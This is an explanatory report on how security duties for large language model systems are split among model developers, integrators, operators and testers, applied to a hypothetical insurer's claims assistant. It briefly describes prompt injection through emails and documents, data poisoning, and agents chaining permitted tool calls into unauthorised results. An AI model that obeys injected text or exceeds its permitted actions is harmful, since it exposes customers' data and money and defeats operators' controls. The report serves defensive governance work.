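# Who is responsible for securing large language models: developers, integrators, operators and security testers

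## The parties to an LLM system and the parts each controls

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. The model itself only produces text, and companies turn it into a product by adding ordinary software, such as a chat window, a search over company documents, or a connection to email or a database. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) use the term "large language model system" for the whole deployed system, including the monitoring and the people who operate it. They point out that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in a system that can write to a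 database.

Typically one company trains the model, another builds an application on it and a third runs the application, while outsiders attack the resulting system to find its weaknesses. Dividing the security work among them starts with establishing who can change each part, because a company cannot repair something it has no access to, even if a contract makes it responsible.

### The parts of a working system

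Picture a customer-service assistant that reads incoming email, looks up orders and issues small refunds.

The model developer, the organisation that trains and releases the model, chooses the training data: web pages, licensed text, sample conversations, and ratings in which people mark one answer as better than another. Parties that work with the model later cannot remove anything from this data. According to Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a model can memorise passages and reproduce them later, so any risks in the data carry over to the model.

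Training produces a file of weights, but Google recommends treating a model as a program because its behaviour depends on too many numbers to inspect by hand.

Serving software loads the weights and runs the model. It relies on frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are maintained by component maintainers, often open-source groups. What each party controls depends heavily on where the weights are stored. In a hosted service, they stay on a supplier's servers, and customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a defined channel between programs. The supplier can then update the model, limit abusive traffic and filter answers from one place. In a packaged model, the weights are stored inside the application or device, and whoever holds the files has to protect them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and cannot recall or patch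 the copies afterward.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the standing instructions (the system prompt), combines the customer's email and the order record into one input, runs the tool calls the model produces and enforces limits such as a ceiling on refunds. An integrator, the organisation that builds the application, writes or configures the harness.

The harness uses a search step called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find relevant passages in documents and add them to the model's input. Employees write some of these passages, customers write others, and emails may come from strangers.

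Tools are functions such as "look up order" or "issue refund". An LLM system that chooses and carries out actions through tools is an agent. User accounts determine who may log in and whose authority a tool call carries. The operator, the organisation that runs and maintains the finished system, opens and closes these accounts.

These parts appear at different stages of a system's life. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide that life into eight stages: data collection, pretraining, alignment after training (adjusting the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones), packaging, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool execution, and deployment with maintenance. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), has a more general sequence, from inception through development, validation, deployment and operation to retirement.

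### What can go wrong

The European standards body ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack that introduces malicious data into training datasets to compromise a system's performance or behaviour (EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). An attacker can alter the dataset itself or contaminate public web pages before anyone collects them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also apply the term to retrieved documents, tool descriptions and stored memories. This broader use is reasonable, but it makes duties harder to assign because the developer cannot clean a document store that belongs to the operator.

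Theft of weights means copying the model files or, with a hosted model, sending enough queries to reconstruct the model approximately from the answers. The thief gets the product of an expensive training run.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. When the text arrives inside a web page, an email or a tool's output, the attack is indirect, and the person using the system may have done nothing wrong. Jailbreaking is a narrower term for getting a model to break its own safety rules. The two overlap, but a prompt injection can also aim to steal data or misuse a tool.

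A system has excessive permissions when it can do more than its task requires. Google gives the example of an application that is meant only to read documents but that an attacker uses to delete them. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the model's weights.

Compromised components are libraries, model files or outside services that bring a weakness or a deliberate alteration into the system. TechInformed's *NSA and Allies Issue AI Supply Chain Risk Guidance* reports that the US National Security Agency and allied agencies single out third-party services among these, because each supplier can introduce vulnerabilities through its own supply chain, its incidents or the resources it shares with other customers.

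Data leakage is the disclosure of confidential information to someone who has no right to it. The remedy depends on where the information was held. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a defence against leaking memorised training text does not protect a document store with loose access rights, and that tight access rights do not protect a secret typed into the system prompt. Three different companies may well have made these three faults.

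### Four roles and two firms

The developer, integrator and operator each control some of the parts above. Security testers, who may be internal teams, contractors, public institutes or independent researchers, attack a model or system to find weaknesses. They control none of the parts, so they can report a flaw, but someone else has to fix it.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. AI News describes a financial services firm that fine-tunes an open-source model for fraud detection, which means training it further on the firm's own data. Under ETSI's definitions, that firm is both a developer and an operator. If it also wrote the surrounding application, it is the integrator too, and if it employs people to attack the resulting system, it holds all four roles. It still depends on the original developer for the data used to train the original model, which it never saw.

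A hypothetical dental practice subscribes to a finished appointment assistant. It doesn't train the model or build the application, but it decides which staff have accounts, which patient files the assistant can search and whether the assistant may send messages without approval. Those decisions make the practice an operator, though only in part, because the vendor runs the servers. ETSI's definition of a system operator also includes businesses that deploy AI under contract for others, so the vendor and the practice both qualify. If a plan for this system made "the operator" responsible for monitoring, it would be unclear whether the vendor or the practice reads the logs.

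The financial firm can settle most of these matters internally, while the dental practice has to ask its supplier, which may decline to answer.

### Doing the work, answering for it and paying for it

If the vendor hires a company to monitor for suspicious refunds or messages, that company does the work, but the vendor may still be accountable, meaning that it must answer for the control and for its failure. Legal liability is separate. A court or regulator decides who pays by applying statutes and contracts, which may not follow the technical division of the system.

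*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for LLM applications, takes its definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. The review criticizes the literature for confusing accountability with transparency, explainability and liability. This criticism seems fair, because a developer can publish a long document about its model without anyone having the standing to demand better, and a company can pay damages without anyone establishing which control failed.

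LAAF, the Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, pairs actors with records. Its four groups are providers, who supply and align the weights; integrators, who build the retrieval, prompts and tools; deployers, who set policy and place the system in a workflow; and overseers, who are internal reviewers and external regulators. A provider answers through model cards (published descriptions of a model) and evaluation reports, an application developer through logs and design records, and a deploying organisation through its allocation of roles and its audit trails. A party that keeps no such records can be named as accountable without being able to explain its actions. Chaturvedi and colleagues present the framework as an unvalidated synthesis of the literature, and they rated only 28 of the 122 studies as high in quality.

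ETSI notes that a system operator can be a "deployer" under the EU AI Act and can become a "provider" by modifying the system. The same organisation may separately be a controller or processor of personal data under data protection law.

### The shared responsibility model and where it strains

Cloud computing faced a version of this problem earlier. A company that rents computing from a supplier doesn't control the building, the machines or, often, the operating system, but it still controls its data and who can log in. Cloud suppliers therefore publish a shared responsibility model, a table that lists which security duties belong to the supplier and which to the customer. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine has to patch the operating system, whereas a customer who buys finished software mostly manages accounts, settings and data.

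*CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes how the American and British cybersecurity agencies' guidance applied the cloud model of shared responsibility to AI, dividing the duties between two primary parties. There are often more than two parties. In *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) describe a model that one organisation produces, a second runs inside its own system and others then use. They expect all these parties to share responsibility and to agree on who performs each practice and how each party will attest to it.

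A third column is easy to add to the table, but the cloud model of shared responsibility still fits LLMs poorly because they receive instructions and data through the same channel and their behaviour is probabilistic.

An LLM receives the system prompt, the order record and the stranger's email through a shared channel, as one stream of text. The harness can label each part, but the model has only been trained to follow those labels and does not always do so. Booth and colleagues call this blurring of the boundary between code and data a unique challenge of the field. In a conventional database application, a programmer can send the command and the customer's input separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Programmers who don't do this leave the application open to SQL injection, the older attack to which Google compares prompt injection.

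If an instruction in a stranger's email makes the refund assistant pay out, the developer could have trained the model to resist such text better, the integrator could have required a person to approve each payment, and the operator could have set a lower refund limit. A cloud responsibility table gives "customer data" a single row with a single owner. In an LLM system, that data can trigger an action, so its contents concern everyone who connected a tool to the model or switched one on.

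LLM behaviour is also probabilistic, so the same input may produce a refusal on one occasion and compliance on the next. If an injected instruction has a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100), while a tester who tries ten times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed. A model developer can state a failure rate measured under certain conditions, which an attacker need not follow, whereas a cloud supplier can state that it has installed a patch.

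Repair is also slower. Google estimates that a complex change to a model, such as a security fix, may take weeks or months of new data and retraining, during which developers intercept inputs or outputs as a stopgap. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn that a system that passes inspection one day may behave dangerously the next, after a model update, a change to the retrieved documents or a shift in how people use it. Different parties typically make those changes, and any such change can invalidate the assurance another party gained from testing. ETSI accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after the parties apply their controls. Some party has to accept this residual risk knowingly.

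### The same roles under five sets of names

Supplier documents use several sets of terms for these parties. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, an industry catalogue of security controls, has versions for model providers, orchestrated service providers (who supply the platforms that integrate and govern models) and application providers. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) adds cloud service providers and AI customers. The consultancy Pivot Point Security (2025) lists six primary roles and their sub-roles for ISO/IEC 22989. The matches below are approximate, particularly for integrators and operators.

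| Role | NIST SP 800-218A | ISO/IEC 22989 | ETSI EN 304 223 | Cloud Security Alliance | LAAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI model producer | AI producer, or AI developer | Developer | Model provider | Provider |
| Integrator | AI system producer | AI partner (system integrator) or AI provider (product or service) | Developer, System Operator or both | Application provider or orchestrated service provider | Integrator |
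| Operator | No exact match; nearest is AI system acquirer | AI customer, or AI provider if it supplies the service to others | System Operator | Nearest is AI customer | Deployer |
| Security tester | None | AI partner (evaluator or auditor) | None | None | Overseer, in part |
| Other named parties | None | AI subject, relevant authorities | Data Custodian, End-user, Affected Entity | Cloud service provider | End user, regulator |

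The meaning of "provider" varies between sources. In LAAF, a provider supplies the weights. In ISO/IEC 22989, an AI provider supplies a platform, product or service, and under the EU AI Act, a provider may be an operator that altered someone else's system. A contract clause that requires "the provider" to fix vulnerabilities could therefore refer to any of three companies.

NIST's operator cell is empty because Booth and colleagues left deployment and operation out of scope. ETSI's security tester cell is empty because ETSI recommends independent testers but does not list them as stakeholders, and so assigns them no duties. Of the five, only ETSI makes the Data Custodian, who controls data permissions and integrity, a primary role. This fills a gap, since the documents in a retrieval store often belong to a department that neither built nor runs the assistant. The vocabulary is not quite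 settled, as ISO is preparing two amendments to its terminology standard.

### Stages that ordinary lifecycle diagrams leave out

Naming a role helps only if the work it should cover is in someone's plan. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) starts a new stage wherever there is a material change in who could attack, what the attacker could reach or how the attacker could reach it, whereas most lifecycle diagrams follow the order in which engineers work. The model has 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. Batzolis and colleagues separate out thirteen of these stages because, in their view, existing frameworks do not clearly distinguish them.

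One worked example concerns two kinds of training that diagrams often merge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of instructions and responses, and the people who curate those pairs could poison them. In alignment, the model learns from human preferences between answers, and the danger comes from the people who rank the answers or from whoever trains the reward model, the secondary model that scores them. A developer that vets its curators but not its raters leaves alignment open to attack.

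Batzolis and colleagues class six of the thirteen stages as omitted entirely from earlier frameworks:

- recording where data came from and what happened to it
- signing model files, so that a recipient can detect tampering
- red teaming, which means testing by simulated attack
- delivering updates after release
- keeping a bill of materials, a list of the components and their origins
- decommissioning

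Another four were hidden inside broader categories: data annotation, synthetic data, alignment, and optimisation. Optimisation includes compressing a finished model, and it deserves a separate owner because a model can look benign at full precision but behave differently once compressed. The remaining three are newer concerns: systems with several models, input validation, and control over what agents may do. An agent can cause harm through a sequence of tool calls that are each permitted but together produce an unauthorised result.

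Roughly, the developer is responsible for most of the missing work on data and the model, and the integrator is responsible for input checks and the technical limits on agents. Updates and decommissioning are harder to allocate. An update passes from the developer through the integrator to the operator, often automatically and without review. When an operator retires a system, access keys may remain valid, and old weights, possibly on a supplier's machines, may still contain extractable data.

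The count of thirteen stages is not very reliable as a measurement. Batzolis and colleagues derived the stages by analysing earlier literature, and they describe their rule for separating stages as a heuristic. They also overstate the novelty. They conclude that none of the frameworks they surveyed covers any of the thirteen stages, yet in their own comparison they credit ETSI and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA with covering decommissioning, and ETSI does devote a phase to end of life. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, whom they leave out of the comparison, already treat tool execution as a separate stage. A different selection of frameworks would give a different number. The model is more useful as a checklist, because an organisation that skips a stage takes on its risk even if the count is wrong.

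Responsibility also passes from one party to another between the four layers, from the data team to the model team, from the model team to distribution, and from the provider to the deployer. Batzolis and colleagues found no external mechanism that checks whether the data team's records are complete before model developers rely on them. The deployer takes on primary accountability at the last handover, typically without being able to see the earlier decisions.

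They then sorted 33 governance provisions, drawn from the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the ISO/IEC standard for AI management, by where in the lifecycle they apply. Of the eleven that apply to the data and model layers, ten shape decisions, such as which data to collect. All 22 that apply later require evidence, such as documents, logs and incident reports. They acknowledge that the sorting is interpretive, and other analysts might place some provisions differently. If the pattern holds, an operator can produce every log and report the rules require while running a model that somebody poisoned before the operator received it.

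## Drawing up a table of who owns what

A hypothetical insurer puts an assistant on its website to answer policyholders' questions about their claims. A software firm builds the assistant on a model it accesses through the model developer's API, and runs the application in its own account with a cloud supplier. The assistant searches the insurer's policy documents and opens claims records, including medical letters and repair estimates from people the insurer doesn't know. It can change a policyholder's contact details, but it cannot approve or pay a claim. The insurer's staff decide which records the assistant may open, monitor the conversations and take over when a policyholder asks for a person. The software firm is the integrator and the insurer is the operator, even though the firm runs the application.

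Before the assistant goes live, these companies need a table with a row for each component and columns for the accountable party, the party that does the work, the evidence required and the person who accepts the residual risk.

### Filling in the columns

Each component should be small enough that one party can change it alone. "The assistant" is too large, because the developer can change the model, the firm the harness and the insurer the permissions. The list should also include things that system diagrams tend to omit, such as the account the assistant uses to open the claims database, the conversation logs and the procedure for switching the assistant off.

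Each row names one accountable company, and preferably one post within it, such as the insurer's head of claims. Company names are safer than ambiguous role names such as "provider". If two names seem to belong in a row, it probably covers two components. For example, "access to claims records" covers both the insurer's decision about which records the assistant may open and the firm's code for checking that the person asking is the claimant. These should be separate rows with different owners.

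Someone other than the party accountable for a task can do the work. Project managers often record these roles in a RACI matrix, which marks each party as responsible (it does the work), accountable, consulted or informed.

Evidence is whatever lets another party check the work, such as a test report, a log or an auditor's certificate. The entry should state who receives it and how often. If the firm keeps a log only on its own servers, the insurer's staff can't use it when a policyholder complains.

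The last column lists the person who accepts the residual risk, including the chance that the model will follow an instruction hidden in a repair estimate. That person needs the authority to stop the service, and the entry needs a date for reviewing the decision. If the cell is empty, the company is taking the risk without anyone having decided to accept it.

### Three checks on each assignment

A table with every cell filled can still be wrong. Most bad assignments give responsibility to a party that cannot see the failure, cannot change the component, or does not bear the loss.

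Suppose the insurer makes the model developer accountable for keeping claims confidential. This assignment fails all three checks. The developer receives text but doesn't know who is logged in, so it cannot tell whether an answer about a broken wrist went to the patient or to a neighbour. It can retrain the model, but it cannot change the code that fetched the record. The policyholder will complain to the insurer rather than the developer.

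The software firm is a better choice for this row. It wrote the code that fetches the record, and it can see which user asked for which claim if it keeps the right logs. But the operator usually pays first, and the firm bears little of the loss unless a contract shifts some of it. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) cites a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy.

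Few assignments pass all three checks, and the remedy depends on which one fails. If the accountable party cannot see the failure, another party has to send it logs or alerts, which go in the evidence column. If it doesn't bear the loss, a contract can give it an incentive to prevent the failure. If it cannot change the component, the assignment is wrong and the row needs another owner.

### CoSAI's five layers and eight personas

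The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project of the standards body OASIS, approved version 1.0 of its framework on 26 May 2026. The framework is a useful template because it is much more detailed than the cloud tables it grew out of. Those tables, including the one Microsoft publishes for AI, have three layers: a platform that runs the model, an application that draws on it, and people's use of the application. CoSAI's framework has five layers and distributes eight "personas", or types of actor, among them.

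| CoSAI layer | Personas | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | AI System Users; AI System Governance | Policyholders and staff; the insurer's risk and compliance officers |
| AI Information | Data Provider | The insurer's claims department |
| AI Application | Application Developer; Agentic Platform and Framework Provider | The software firm; the maker of the agent framework it uses |
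| AI Platform | AI Platform Provider; AI Model Serving; Agentic Platform and Framework Provider | The cloud supplier; the model developer's hosted service; the framework maker |
| AI Model Provider | Model Provider | The model developer |

Requirements pass down from the business layer. If a regulator limits how long the insurer may keep medical data, that rule becomes a retention period for the assistant's session records and then a log setting on the platform. The framework's central principle is that each component has exactly one accountable party.

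CoSAI illustrates the principle with a case similar to the insurer's, in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from one another. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and maintaining incident procedures. These assignments pass the second check because each party can change what it is accountable for.

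CoSAI's *Who's responsible when AI goes wrong*, which announces the framework, somewhat overstates its case when it presents the model layer as the answer to a consistent blind spot. CoSAI's comparison lists training data as "not addressed" in three-layer models, but Microsoft's platform layer already includes safeguarding the training data and the weights. CoSAI adds a separate owner for the model layer, which matters to the insurer because its model developer and its cloud supplier are different companies.

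The framework's responsibility matrices have at most five columns for the eight personas, and none for the Data Provider or AI Model Serving personas. A single column headed "End User/Organization" covers both the policyholder and the insurer. The matrix therefore makes both accountable for identity and access management, which makes sense only for the insurer.

The matrices also mark the application developer as accountable for application design and the end user or organisation as responsible for it. Under the RACI convention, this means the insurer would do the design work and the software firm would answer for it, but for the insurer's assistant, the firm does both. A company that copied the matrices would repeat these errors, so it is better to use the layers as a checklist for finding components and assign the owners from scratch.

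### Operating models and prompts

CoSAI divides duties according to what the customer has bought. In AI software as a service (AI-SaaS), the customer buys a finished application such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. In AI platform as a service (AI-PaaS), the customer builds its own application on a supplier's models, for instance through Amazon Bedrock. Agent-PaaS adds ready-made software for coordinating agents. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents only machines and runs the model itself.

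The insurer's assistant fits two of these operating models. The insurer buys a finished application from the software firm, which is AI-SaaS, and the firm builds that application on a hosted model, which is AI-PaaS. The "customer" is therefore the insurer in the first contract and the firm in the second. CoSAI accepts that one system may mix operating models and suggests defining the operating model for each component. The insurer therefore needs to settle who the customer is before it reads across any row of the table.

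The summary matrix is the weakest part of the framework. It crosses the five layers with the four operating models, giving twenty combinations, and describes the customer's and the provider's position in each. The provider's entry is always "provider-managed", which the legend defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. But in seven combinations the customer's entry is "customer-owned", defined as full accountability with no default controls from the provider. These definitions contradict each other when applied to the same layer. Perhaps CoSAI meant that the provider manages whatever portion it supplies, but an entry that never varies gives the reader no information. The appendix is more useful. For rented machines, it assigns computing, storage and networks to the provider, and the operating system, model serving, safeguards and monitoring to the customer.

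A separate table assigns each kind of prompt, meaning each kind of text that enters the model, to the party responsible for its condition.

| Kind of text | IaaS | PaaS | SaaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user types | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Planning, tool-calling and multi-step prompts | Customer | Agentic provider | Application developer |
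| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

Dividing up the input this way improves on the single "customer data" row of a cloud table, because it lets the companies ask where a harmful instruction came in. However, several of the assignments fail the checks.

Under SaaS, the application developer owns the retrieved documents. For the insurer's assistant, that would make the software firm responsible for medical letters and repair estimates in the insurer's files, which the firm didn't collect and may have no right to alter. The firm can control how its harness labels and filters those documents, so the filter and the documents belong in separate rows. Built-in safety prompts are also a problem to assign, because when a customer downloads open weights and runs them on rented machines, the model provider cannot tell whether the customer has removed the prompts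 and cannot restore them.

The table has no separate row for tool output, which can contain injected instructions just as a retrieved document can. An insurer that later lets the assistant read incoming email would need to add that row.

### Autonomy levels and shared accountability

CoSAI grades agents' autonomy from L0 to L5, adapting the scale that the engineering body SAE uses for self-driving cars. The accountable party and the evidence both change with the level.

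| Level | What people do | Who answers for the agent's behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (no automation), L1 (human-initiated) | Start every action themselves | The end user or organisation | A list of authorised tools; ordinary application logs |
| L2 (human-approved), L3 (human-supervised) | Approve plans, or actively watch | The application developer | Also proof that approvals or safeguards work, records of attempts to cross limits, and quarterly tests of the human override |
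| L4 (human-on-loop), L5 (full autonomy) | Handle exceptions, or review afterwards | The application developer and the agentic provider together | Also permission reviews, full action logs, escalation tests, and shutdown tests monthly or after each deployment |

The last row breaks the framework's rule that a component has exactly one accountable party. CoSAI doesn't explain the exception. The likely reason is that an agent's behaviour results from the model, the prompt, the tools, the permissions and the text it receives, rather than being a component itself. No single party can change all five.

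A second difficulty is that the insurer can change who is accountable for its assistant just by reassigning staff. While staff actively watch the assistant's conversations, it is at L3, and the software firm answers for its behaviour. If the insurer moves those staff to other work and asks them to deal only with exceptions, the assistant is at L4, and the maker of the agent framework becomes jointly accountable, even though the software hasn't changed and the framework maker had no say in the staffing. That maker may be an open-source group that has never heard of the insurer, in which case it cannot see the failure and bears none of the loss.

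The levels also create a poor incentive, because an operator can reduce its share of the accountability by supervising less. CoSAI limits this by keeping the organisation accountable for the boundaries of autonomous operation, the escalation rules and the capacity to intervene. It also advises companies to review the classification every quarter for agents at L3 or above, and to demand contractual accountability from agentic providers at L5. The levels are a good guide to how much evidence to collect, but an unreliable guide to who is accountable when the assistant misbehaves.

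CoSAI's example of an intervention scheme has a related weakness. It runs from automated "soft guidance" to an emergency shutdown ordered by an executive, and it allows only seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation. An incident commander has the authority to order that halt. If the commander works for the insurer and the off switch is on the software firm's servers, the commander depends on the firm to carry out the order.

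### What counts as evidence

CoSAI sorts evidence into policies and approvals, technical documents, operating logs, assessments such as penetration tests, and attestations from outside auditors. It then lists the minimum evidence to request from each type of supplier. A model provider should provide a model card, documents on the training data, bias evaluations, red-team results and a bill of materials. A cloud supplier should provide a summary of its penetration tests, its time limits for responding to incidents and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor examines whether the supplier's controls worked over a period. A provider of AI agents should also provide a SOC 2 report, along with documents describing how its agents behave and how a person can override them. A supplier of finished applications should provide all the evidence that applies to the components it uses.

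The insurer therefore needs to ask the software firm for the model developer's documents as well as the firm's own. The firm may not have the developer's documents, and even if it does, they are hard to compare with those of other developers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy paper from the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges that companies use their own methods to test their agents' resistance to prompt injection and that nobody independently verifies the results. Two developers could both report a low failure rate but have measured different things.

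Adversarial testing appears at three of CoSAI's layers: application, platform and model, but no persona represents the tester. Model Serving has a duty to simulate attacks on its own systems, so the supplier examines its own work, and nobody is assigned to attack the assembled assistant. This gap is serious because an injection that begins in a claims file and ends in a database change crosses all three layers. The insurer has to add a row for testing the whole system and name an owner for the results.

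CoSAI also doesn't specify what happens to an accountable party that fails, leaving consequences to law, contracts and company policy. Bovens's definition of accountability requires that consequences may follow, so CoSAI's table meets only part of it by providing the names and the evidence.

### Who owns an agent's identity

An agent's identity is the account under which it acts, together with its keys and permissions. The account's owner can restrict its permissions, set an expiry date and revoke it. The account name also appears in the logs, so if the insurer's assistant opened claims under an employee's login, the logs would show the employee as having opened them. Such confusion is common. In a survey covered in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access* (2026), 43 per cent of organisations ran agents under shared or generic accounts.

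In CoSAI's table, the deploying organisation is accountable for identity and access management, and the platform provider does the work. That row does not distinguish an agent's account from an employee's.

Microsoft's three-layer model puts identity and access under usage and doesn't mention agents' accounts. Its general rule assigns security duties to whoever performs the task. This rule works less well for identity than for patching a server, because one company issues the account, another stores the keys and a piece of software uses them. Microsoft's newer product guidance is more specific. *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) tells customers to create a dedicated identity for each agent, write down what it may do and why, and assign a human owner for approvals and incidents. Microsoft expects every agent in Entra, its identity service, to have a human sponsor, and the software alerts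 the customer to reassign the role when that person leaves. Microsoft also recommends a single registry listing each agent's owner, purpose, platform and access.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides responsibility in a similar way for AgentCore Runtime, which hosts agents in small, isolated virtual machines. CoSAI notes that AWS has no published responsibility model for AI, but AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* contains one for this service. AWS secures the machines and the isolation between them, and the customer sets the agent's permissions. Any code running inside the virtual machine can obtain the credentials of the agent's role, so if the customer grants broad permissions, all of that code can use them. The customer must also match each session to the right user. If the software firm gets this wrong, one policyholder could end up in another's conversation.

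The "customer" here is the software firm, because it holds the cloud account. AWS gives a similar example of a company that runs a customer-service agent for several client businesses. AWS divides responsibility only between itself and its customer, so its division doesn't cover the insurer. The assistant therefore needs two identities with different owners. The firm owns the assistant's role in the cloud account, and the insurer owns its account in the claims database, which the insurer issues and can revoke without asking the firm.

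Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which it runs. Anthropic's users can allow each action, block it or require approval for it. Anthropic does not assign responsibility for the agent's identity to anyone.

### Who answers for what the agent does

The schemes differ more over actions. AWS makes the customer responsible for everything that runs inside the virtual machine, including preventing prompt injection. CoSAI holds the model provider accountable for the model's own susceptibility to it. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections and monitors traffic for attacks. Because these safeguards are no guarantee, it also tells customers to choose tools, data and permissions carefully. It concludes that security depends on "choices made by every party involved". This describes the defences accurately, but an insurer's table needs a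 specific owner for each entry.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* gives a technical reason for placing the main duty outside the model. An LLM can follow an instruction to respect a boundary but can't reliably enforce one, so AWS wants fixed controls around the agent to limit which tools and data it can reach. If that is right, the party that configures those controls can prevent more harm than the party that trained the model. The argument is good, although AWS sells such controls and has an interest in the conclusion. The developer is still responsible too, because an agent with tightly limited tools can misuse the ones it has.

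Microsoft's product guidance makes the human owner responsible for approvals and incident response, though its three-layer model doesn't say who answers for an agent's actions. How much a sponsor can do depends on the tools available. Microsoft states that Agent 365, its service for managing agents, supplies identity, policy and monitoring but does not enforce behaviour while an agent runs. *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, a commentary published on Mondaq, warns that a sponsor without real powers is only a name in an inventory. AWS similarly warns that people who must approve every action begin to do so by reflex, and that liability shifts to reviewers who were bound to fail.

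The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) gives the clearest answer. The Alliance's AI Controls Matrix distributes 247 control objectives among five supply-chain roles, and Agent 3SRM extends it to a ten-layer architecture for agents. The model introduces an Agent Owner, who has ultimate accountability for everything the agent does and cannot delegate it. It also traces accountability when agents hand work to other agents. The Alliance's published summary doesn't explain how to decide which company is the Agent Owner, so the insurer and the software firm could each name the other.

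| Scheme | Who owns the agent's identity? | Who answers for its actions? |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | The deploying organisation; the platform provider does the work | Depends on the level of autonomy; shared at L4 and L5 |
| Microsoft | The customer, through a named person | That person handles approvals and incidents; the three-layer model is silent on agents |
| AWS | The customer that holds the cloud account | The same customer |
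| Anthropic | No named owner | Every party, each for its own choices |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Not covered in the published summary | The Agent Owner, who cannot delegate it |

The schemes that assign responsibility for identity all place it on the customer's side, and they differ mainly on who counts as the customer. CoSAI and the Alliance conflict directly on who is accountable for an agent's actions. As the agent becomes more autonomous, CoSAI moves accountability towards the suppliers, while the Alliance leaves it with one owner.

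The Alliance's approach is better for the insurer, provided that it adds to the component rows rather than replacing them. The table can have one row for the assistant's conduct as a whole, with the insurer as the non-delegable owner. The insurer chose to deploy the assistant, hears the complaints, bears most of the loss and can cut off access to the claims database. It cannot repair the harness or the model, so those rows stay with the firm and the developer. Without those rows, the insurer alone would be responsible for faults that the other two companies are able to fix.

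Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these schemes improves outcomes, such as by reducing incidents or speeding up repairs. CoSAI claims that clear accountability eliminates finger-pointing and speeds up suppliers' responses, but offers no data. One success measure in its implementation plan is that a company has mapped all its AI systems to the framework's layers, which a company could achieve while assigning every system badly. AWS cites its operating experience as evidence. A modest test would be to give several people the same table and a set of past incidents, and see whether they name the same owners. CoSAI's plan includes a review of past incidents and a rehearsal with suppliers, so a company following it could collect this evidence itself.

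### The insurer's table

The table below applies the three checks to the assistant. It names posts within the insurer wherever someone has to accept a risk.

| Component | Accountable party | Who does the work | Evidence owed | Who accepts the residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, including its resistance to injected text | Model developer | Model developer | Model card, red-team results, notice of new versions | Insurer's security chief |
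| Isolation of the servers | Cloud supplier | Cloud supplier | SOC 2 report, incident notices | Insurer's security chief |
| System prompt, harness and document filter | Software firm | Software firm | Design documents, test results for each release | Insurer's security chief |
| Open-source libraries | Software firm | Component maintainers write fixes; the firm installs them | Bill of materials, patch record | Insurer's security chief |
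| Check that policyholders see only their own claims | Software firm | Software firm | Test results, access logs | Insurer's head of claims |
| Choice of records the assistant may open | Insurer | Claims department | Data classification, signed approval | Insurer's head of claims |
| Documents in the claims files | Insurer | Claims department | Record of who supplied each document | Insurer's head of claims |
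| Assistant's account in the claims database | Insurer | Insurer's IT department | Registry entry, access reviews, revocation test | Insurer's security chief |
| Rules on what the assistant may do without approval | Insurer | Claims department | Written limits, quarterly review | Insurer's head of claims |
| Monitoring of conversations | Insurer | The firm supplies logs; the insurer's staff read them | Alert records, staffing rota | Insurer's head of claims |
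| Security test of the whole system | Insurer | Independent testers | Report with an owner for each finding | Insurer's security chief |
| The assistant's conduct as a whole | Insurer | Head of claims, with reports from every supplier | Incident reports, shutdown test | Insurer's chief executive |

The last column lists only the insurer's people. The software firm can accept a risk to its own business, but it has no standing to accept the risk of exposing policyholders' medical letters. The insurer can't consult every policyholder, so it accepts that risk for them and must be able to justify the decision.

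The model row is the least satisfactory because the developer can change the model but sees little of what goes wrong in the insurer's service and loses almost nothing when it does. The insurer is one customer among many and may get no more than the published model card. If so, the evidence cell should record what the developer supplies, and the security chief should decide whether to accept the risk on that basis or pay for more tests.

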